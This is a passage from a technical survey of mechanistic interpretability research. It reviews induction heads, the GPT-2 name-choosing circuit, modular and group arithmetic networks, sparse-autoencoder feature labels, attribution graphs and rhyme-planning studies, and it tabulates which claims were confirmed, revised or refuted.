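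Most of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from what each group measured. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads may also help function-vector heads develop. Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. Because they ablated heads only in finished models, their ablations can't rule out that induction was a necessary stage.

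Function vectors pass a demanding test by carrying a task into a prompt that doesn't show it. Heads that seem to have a clear role can fail a similar test. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a head in the language model Qwen that was important for adding and subtracting times of day. Restoring the head's activation after ablation repaired 82% of the damage, but copying the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not make the model add. The copy raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, while a control copy between prompts that required the same operation raised it by 1.338. The head carried some information about the prompt, but apparently not the instruction to add.

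### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this with a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching. This method takes the signal one head sends to another along a particular route and replaces it with the signal the head would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. They first found heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, and called them name movers. To check that these heads copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time,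 compared with less than 20% for an average head. Earlier in the network, they found S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John", and duplicate-token heads, which detect that "John" has appeared before.

Induction heads also turned up, but here they signal the position of the repeated name instead of copying the word after it. A head's behaviour in one setting is therefore an unreliable guide to its role in another.

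Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's performance by the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56. They then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, and the difference fell by 0.46. The circuit therefore had a faithfulness of

(3.56 − 0.46) / 3.56 ≈ 87%.

This diagram omits the MLPs because they kept working normally throughout. When the researchers knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the diagram is missing parts necessary for the task.

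When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads then performed the same function. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and guessed that they arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* shows that such compensation is widespread, though imperfect and noisy. Up to about 30% of it may come from a step that rescales activations rather than from backup components.

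Backup heads also make 87% less reassuring than it sounds. If a model has two routes to an answer, a diagram that shows only one can still reproduce the model's performance. Wang and colleagues therefore required that removing any set of heads K should affect the circuit C and the full model M alike. With F for average performance, the quantity

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should always be small. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model than theirs did, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, yet it did worse when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Matching the model's output is evidently a poor way to choose between circuits.

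### New sentences for the same circuit

The three-step algorithm implies that the model should fail on unfamiliar sentences in which both names appear twice, because it would discard both and have no name left to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. The diagram correctly suggested a weakness, but the algorithm does not explain why the model still ranked the right name higher in about three quarters of cases.

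In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on such sentences. The table shows the difference between the scores for the right and wrong names.

| Sentence | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Correct name appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
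| Correct name appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

When a prompt repeated both "John" and "Mary", a circuit that should have failed outperformed the full model because of the way researchers isolate the circuit. In the diagram, the heads that detect duplicates receive input only at the second "John", so isolating the circuit cuts off their input from every other word. They cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and the circuit always suppresses "John". The full model has no such restriction, and at least one of its S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the two repeated names.

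Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The new circuits used all the same heads as the original and shared 92% and 85% of its connections. The added connections were routes from the extra words. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, which is fair as a claim about which heads take part. But the original diagram failed to explain how the model handles these sentences, because its success depended on connections that the experimenters had cut.

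The 87% figure also depends on how the circuit was tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used quite the same procedure. Some studies removed whole components and others removed individual connections, and they differed in the values they used to replace activations. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. Miller and colleagues found that such choices greatly change the scores, and they argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

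The size of a circuit depends on the faithfulness threshold. According to *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a circuit for this task in a normally trained model needed 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A diagram small enough to read may therefore leave out thousands of connections that each contribute a little.

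Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran three strict statistical tests on six published circuits. A circuit had to match the full model, contain everything relevant to the task, and contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits deliberately built into a model passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The name circuit failed all three, while an induction circuit failed only the first. Shi and colleagues add that the discovered circuits were still far better than random ones.

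### Addition on a clock face

Researchers have a better chance of fully explaining small networks trained on arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. When they broke down the weights for the input numbers into waves, only a few frequencies stood out. This pattern suggests that the network places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation.

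A clock face shows how this works for 5 + 9 modulo 12. Each step is 30°, so 5 is a rotation of 150° and 9 is a rotation of 270°. Together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and it can combine two angles by multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(30° × (5 + 9 − c)). The score is highest for c = 2, but 1 and 3 come close behind. A second circle, on which each step is 150°, separates them:

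| Possible answer | 30° steps | 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With both circles, the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 1 instead of 0.13, which explains why a network would use several frequencies.

If the account is right, the network should depend only on the frequencies that stand out in its weights. Redwood Research reports that zeroing these key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while zeroing other frequencies at random had no effect. A commenter on the same post who tested the account by causal scrubbing reports that it held up quite well.

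Frequency ablation confirms that the network uses circles, but not that it rotates around them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that use the same circles but average the two input points instead. For 5 and 9, at 150° and 270°, the average lies in the direction of 210°, halfway between them. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is again 2 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza and the rotation method the clock.

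Unlike the clock method, the pizza method fails on a single circle when the two inputs are opposite each other. The average of 5 and 11, for example, lies at the centre of the clock face, which has no direction. In general, the pizza method multiplies the score from each circle by |cos((α − β)/2)|, which is 0.5 for 5 and 9 and 0 for 5 and 11. Real networks get round this by using several circles, since inputs that are nearly opposite on one are usually closer on another.

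An experiment can therefore separate the two methods by varying the distance between the inputs while keeping their sum the same, and checking whether the network's confidence changes. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended towards the clock, and networks with attention fixed to be uniform tended towards the pizza. Removing the key frequencies would cripple either kind of network, so a researcher who ran only that test could have confirmed the wrong algorithm.

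### Matrices or subgroups

The same problem led to an open dispute over a harder task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations in which each can be undone and doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards are an example.

Chughtai and colleagues drew on representation theory, which describes each operation by a matrix ρ so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing two operations in a row. The rotations of a clock face are a simple case. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

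trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the most obvious matrices for card arrangements, this score counts the cards that c puts in the same place as b followed by a. It is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for any other, because if four cards are in the right place, the fifth must be too.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. All the rearrangements that move the first item to fourth place form a coset. If b moves the first item to fourth place, and a then moves the item in fourth place to second, the combined rearrangement moves the first item to second place. In this account, the network's hidden units respond to whether the inputs belong to particular cosets, and the network combines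 many such facts until only one answer fits, without ever multiplying matrices.

The card example shows how both accounts could pass causal tests. Suppose each coset fact gives one vote to every answer consistent with it. The correct answer then gets five votes and any other gets at most three, as with the trace. No experiment that looks only at the answers could separate the accounts. Ablating all the network's information about where cards go would not help either, because the network needs that information under both accounts. The accounts differ over what the hidden units compute from it, so a useful test has to intervene on those units. Stander and colleagues did so and report that the results favour cosets.

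Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found structure in the hidden units that neither account had described, and proposed a fuller explanation that draws on both. They then used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without running it on every input. A vague or mistaken explanation helps little with such a proof, because the proof has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out.

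For rearrangements of five items, a proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, and checking it took about a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The earlier explanations on their own gave no useful guarantee, which is strong evidence that both were incomplete. The other 55% of networks may lack the guarantee because the new explanation does not fit them, or only because the proof underestimated their accuracy.

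| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Induction heads drive in-context learning in small models without MLPs | Confirmed |
| The standard two-head diagram explains how they work on real text | Revised: it recovers 35% of their contribution, and fuller versions up to 91% |
| Induction heads drive learning from examples in larger models | Refuted for finished models; they may matter during training |
| GPT-2's name movers copy names to the output | Confirmed, with backups that take over |
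| The 26-head circuit is a complete account of how GPT-2 chooses the name | Refuted: some ablations affect it and the model very differently |
| GPT-2 chooses a name by discarding repeated ones | Revised: it fits the original sentences but not those that repeat both names |
| Networks for modular addition use a few circular frequencies | Confirmed |
| They add by rotation | Revised: some do, others average |
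| Group networks multiply matrices, or combine coset facts | Contested, with proofs suggesting that each account is partial |

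## Feature labels and attribution graphs in large language models

Tracing a circuit one attention head at a time is slow even in a small model. The diagram of GPT-2's name circuit also left out the MLPs, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A newer approach automates much of the work. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a layer's activity into features, a language model writes a label for each feature, and another program draws a diagram with arrows showing how the features influence one another. The diagram is easier to read than one made of neurons, but it can mislead if the labels or arrows are wrong.

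### How a feature gets its label

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. Given a layer's activations x, they compute

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The list a has one number per feature, and σ sets most of these to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Training adjusts the weights until x̂ is close to x. Each feature's row of W_enc determines when it is active, and its column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the activations.

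To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at the passages that activate it most and describes what they have in common. Only the encoder determines which passages these are, so the label describes what triggers the feature. The passages don't show what the feature does, which depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers use that direction. A feature that fires on the word "primary" might make the model write "primary", make it write "school", or have no noticeable effect.

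### Neurons explained by GPT-4

Steven Bills and colleagues introduced this kind of automatic labelling in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,700 descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

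Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of these top descriptions and tested them in two ways. The observational test checks whether a neuron fires on every string that fits its description and on no others. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the strings they fired on fitted those descriptions. A neuron described as responding to days of the week did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in another sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions still did far better than chance, with a combined accuracy score of 0.56, compared with zero when they were paired with random neurons.

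A description can score well and still be half wrong. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000" and "2001". The score will be perfect unless "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

The intervention test checks whether the model uses a neuron to represent a concept. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. They then ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's descriptions tied them to a concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and changed a growing share of them together. On most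 tasks, this worked about as well as changing random neurons, except for numbers, where it worked modestly better. Changing neurons whose activations tracked the concept worked much better, although this comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers picked those neurons using the test prompts.

The results are strong evidence against using such descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. The described neurons may still affect the model's output, however. The single-neuron test requires one neuron to represent a whole concept, so a neuron that represents the concept jointly with hundreds of others would fail.

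### Input features and output features

SAE features are meant to separate concepts that are spread over many neurons, but researchers still label them by what activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a feature's trigger matches its effect. For each feature, they passed the decoder direction through the model's output stage and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list.

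For the output score, they ran the model on "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified and found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) p.

The output score is P with the amplification minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracketed factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly the gain in the token's probability.

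Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Features in between scored low on both, and very few features in any layer scored high on both.

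One feature in layer 8 fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Its input score was 0, meaning that none of the tokens that activated it most were on its list of hair words, so a label based on those tokens could easily have missed what it does.

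Features with an output score below 0.01 made up about 60% of the sample. Removing them made steering more successful on average, while removing the same number at random did not help. This result is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success depend on the same 20 tokens. AxBench, an outside benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. The figures are for two layers of the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model.

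| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues' filter produced a 1.9-fold gain in layer 20 and a 1.2-fold gain in layer 31 over their own unfiltered results. They describe the gain as two- to threefold because they compare their filtered results with AxBench's published ones. The filter works by discarding poor features, so it doesn't make any feature steer better.

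A feature with a low output score can still affect what the model does. Features in the middle layers may work mainly by activating later features, which a list of favoured tokens would not capture. But the scores show that a label based on what triggers a feature is usually a poor guide to which words it will promote.

### Steering as a test of labels

People often check a feature's label by amplifying the feature and seeing whether the model's text changes to match. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that testing a single strength is not enough. They studied a feature in the language model Qwen3-1.7B and labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because the passages that activated it most strongly contained statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" while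 adding or subtracting different amounts of the feature's direction.

| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

Subtracting the direction reduced disclaimers, as expected from its label, but adding it reduced them too. At a steering strength of +500, the model often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, describing itself as deep in introspection. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at this strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so part of the change may have come from the model breaking down.

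A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as normal. The researchers were subtracting the direction, so the drop in disclaimers is what we would expect from the label. The label is incomplete rather than wrong, because it doesn't account for the change in voice.

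Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also preregistered a rule for detecting such switches and applied it to the 50 Qwen features most associated with the model's introspective style. They found no further coherent case, and even the disclaimer feature did not satisfy the rule. They attribute this to Qwen's text degrading at the strengths needed to change its style. If so, the screen cannot show whether such switches are rare. Degraded text can also look like a switch. A feature labelled "metaphysical questions" seemed to change its effect at high strength, but 88.9% of the answers at that strength were word loops or nonsense.

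Features can also have a joint role that none of their labels describes. In Qwen, subtracting any one of the disclaimer feature, a "philosophy of mind" feature or a "wonder" feature at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers subtracted all three together, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless codes in place of content. Five other sets of three features, matched for total strength, produced no such codes in 360 answers. Seven answers are not many, but the control makes it unlikely that the size of the change alone caused the codes.

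In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used separate experiments to test what activates a feature and what effect it has. After training SAEs on a model that plans a car's path from a single camera, they edited road scenes to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features responded. They then amplified the most responsive features one at a time in unedited scenes and measured how the planned braking changed.

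The direction of the change in braking matched the feature's response to the edit in 61% of cases. The size of the response and the size of the braking effect had a correlation of 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues call the agreement consistently positive but acknowledge that some features do not translate cleanly into braking. These results weakly support the claim that features responding to a stop sign make the car brake. Some of these features may be input features, like the one for "primary".

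### Labels that depend on the dictionary

Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many features it has, and this choice affects which labels exist. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a good SAE finds a unique and complete list of a model's basic features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that some were new to it, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. They also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs and found that a large SAE's features were often combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not basic units.

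A statement such as "the model has a feature for deception" may depend on which sparse autoencoder (SAE) was used. A larger SAE might have a deception feature that a smaller one lacks, and another SAE might represent the same activity as a combination of several features with different labels. Leask and colleagues still consider SAEs useful and suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

Labels can also look convincing when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores for how well labels fit SAE features can be similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words, and a language model can describe them accurately. Those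 labels would correctly describe the text, but not anything the network learned in training. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a feature is part of any learned computation.

### From features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph adds arrows between the labelled features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses such graphs to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku does arithmetic, recalls facts and writes rhymes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

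The MLPs are the main obstacle because one feature's effect on another through an MLP depends on everything else that is active. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model.

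The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. With 10 million features, the version for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was used for the most widely discussed graphs, had 30 million features but a larger reconstruction error, at 21.7% compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

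To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy so that it produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. They run the original, record the transcoder's error at each point and add it to the copy as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee the matching output, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

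With these parts fixed, the influence of an active feature s on a later feature t is a simple product,

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the paths from s to t. Suppose that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin". Its arrow then has a strength of 2. If "capital" contributes another 1.5 and the recorded errors contribute −0.5, the "Austin" feature receives 3 in total.

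A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the boxes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. People then group similar features by hand and name the groups. The finished graph shows what information attention moved between words, but not why the model attended to those words, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

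### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to form hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When the researchers inverted the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, and its last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, inverting the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results supported the separate paths, but the explanation of the wrong digits predicted only one of the two answers.

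In a more systematic comparison with interventions, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. The same change to the original model and to the corrected copy had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. A single arrow is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain from the prompt to the answer. The case-study interventions also kept attention patterns fixed, so they could not reveal effects that work by changing where the model attends.

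Many attribution graphs are never tested because they do not suggest a clear hypothesis. According to Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research summaries, Anthropic's method gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. Successful interventions in published case studies therefore come from the prompts where researchers could interpret the graph.

Other ways of scoring a feature's influence have done worse. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested three attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, on SAE features in GPT-2 small. When the sentiment classifier was a small neural network, the methods' rankings of features agreed with one another fairly well (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). But their correlation with the size of the steering effects was at most 0.28, and they did not reliably predict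 the direction. Part of the mismatch may come from the design, because the attribution scores explained the output of a classifier trained on the SAE features, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Even so, attribution results still need to be tested by intervention when the methods agree with one another.

### Swapping Texas for another state

In 2026, two teams outside Anthropic tested attribution graphs against controls. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used Gemma-2-2B and prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their program groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts and gives the groups labels such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". To test the groups, they suppressed those for one state, amplified those for another, and checked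 whether the model named the second state's capital. As a control, they did the same with random features from the same layers.

| Prompt asks for | Success with labelled groups (%) | Success with random features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing a city | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| The author of a book with a given character | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| The founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7 | 7.6 |
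| The first name of a work's painter | 18.9 | 1.1 |

The labels evidently added information beyond the graph's ranking of features. For state capitals, interventions on the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, succeeded only 4.2% of the time. Birardi and Paulo also let attention patterns change during the intervention, which makes their test more demanding than Anthropic's in that respect.

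The success rates come from a lenient test, however, because a swap counted if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for a strength that worked. Some combinations include the group that directly promotes the answer. Amplifying "say Austin" and getting "Austin" confirms the label on that group, but not the more interesting interpretation of the graph, that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin.

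The random control also exposed a weakness in tests that only suppress features. In three of the four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer.

The same approach works less decisively in image generators. The image generator FLUX.1 tends to draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced the influences on the model's "red" feature and found other features that responded to objects usually coloured red. They suppressed the red feature together with three of these, and compared the resulting pictures with those produced by suppressing it together with three features that tended to be active at the same time. An annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

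The requested colour appeared in 36.2% of pictures without any intervention, 56.2% after suppressing the red feature alone, 76.7% after also suppressing features active alongside it, and 82.1% when the additional features came from the graph instead. The last two figures do not differ significantly, so a researcher could have got most of the benefit without the graph. Suppressing the graph's features ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of pictures against 21.7% for the co-active features.

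Mazur and colleagues tested a negative arrow in one graph, which suggested that a feature active on the word "dog" held back features for cats. Inverting this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in 1 of 36 pictures. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of pictures. This is evidence that the feature does hold back cat features, but the researchers also suppressed the dog features less strongly in the combined test, so the comparison changed two things.

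### Does a model plan its rhymes?

The best-known claim from an attribution graph is about rhyming, and several groups have now looked for the same mechanism in other models. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a second line ending in "rabbit". It might choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of that line, or choose it beforehand and write towards it. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

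*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarizes tests of the claim that the model plans the last word of a line of poetry before writing the line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", at one position in the text at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word there made the line end with that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the model can use a plan stored at the line break. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, so either the model does not always plan or the transcoder misses some of its plans.

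The evidence from open models is mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen found an interpretable rhyming circuit in larger Qwen3 models, but it differs from the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues described and works later in the line. The model starts the second line with little planning. When features detect that the line is about to end, they make the model attend back to the end of the previous line. Rhyming features then stay active until the model produces a rhyme, so it prepares the rhyme slightly ahead of time.

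*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break and at later positions. Only the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models had a clear advantage at the line break. This fits the idea that planning appears as models get larger, though a probe shows only that the information is present.

A different paper with a similar title, *What's the plan?* (2026), provides causal evidence in a mid-sized model. A feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line ending in such a word. It is not active at the break after the second line, where no rhyme is due. Steering with this feature produces the rhyme, and it tends to fire at the same two positions where steering towards a rhyme works. Llama 3.1 8B has a feature that responds to the same words but not to the line break. The two features could easily get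 the same label, although only the one in Gemma seems to take part in planning.

Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. Of 444 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all 247 the intervention worked best at the last token before the rhyming word. When he steered at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines and the rhyme did not change. His choice of features may explain this. He selected them by the words their decoder directions promote, so they were output features, and adding one is likely to produce its word immediately whether or not the model has a plan.

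He therefore ran another test that used no features. He replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. A plan at the line break is therefore unlikely to be important in these models. They may instead attend back to the word they have to rhyme with. Jacopin regards the result as limiting the scope of Lindsey and colleagues' finding, not refuting it. That seems right, since none of his experiments involved Claude.

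| Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's best descriptions predict when GPT-2 XL's neurons fire | Label | Revised: better than chance, but with many errors in both directions |
| They identify the neurons that the model uses for a concept | Label | Refuted for most concepts tested; slight support for numbers |
| An SAE feature promotes the words that trigger it | Label | Refuted for most features in two Gemma 2 models |
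| Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature produces disclaimers | Label | Revised: adding it also reduces them, though the text degrades |
| Features that respond to stop signs and red lights make a driving model brake | Label | Revised: the direction matched in 61% of cases |
| SAEs find a unique and complete set of features | Label | Refuted |
| Arrows predict how ablating one feature affects another | Graph | Confirmed on average, but less reliable across many layers |
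| Claude 3.5 Haiku adds through separate paths for the last digit and the size | Graph | Confirmed for the sum tested |
| Labelled groups control which answer Gemma-2-2B gives | Graph | Confirmed for capitals and authors; weaker for founders and painters |
| Graphs find better features for correcting colours than co-activation does | Graph | Unresolved for colour, with fewer ruined objects |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before writing the line | Graph | Confirmed, with planned-word features in about half of the poems |
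| Other models choose it at the line break too | Graph | Revised: supported in Gemma 2 9B, but not in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters |

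## When the causal test itself misleads

Jacopin found no sign of a rhyming plan at the line break in four open models. A null result like this counts against a claim only when the intervention would have had an effect if the claim were true. A positive result can also mislead, because an intervention may produce the predicted effect through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

### Damage that repairs itself

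McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual prompts in *The Hydra Effect*. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer while every other layer keeps its normal output. Its total effect is how far that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the layers that follow.

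The later layers were compensating for the ablated one. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. This compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only about 3, and a researcher might dismiss the layer as unimportant.

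Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout explained GPT-2's backup heads. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation for such repair, because their model was trained without dropout. They suggest that training itself may sometimes break components and so favor networks that can cope, but they did not test this. They also warn that more important components may be more robust to ablation, in which case ranking components by ablation damage could put some in the wrong order. The repair was only partial, however, so ablation damage still carries some information.

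A component can look unnecessary when it is removed, even if no other component changes to compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Setting either unit to 0 leaves the output unchanged because the other still copies X.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
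|---|---|---|
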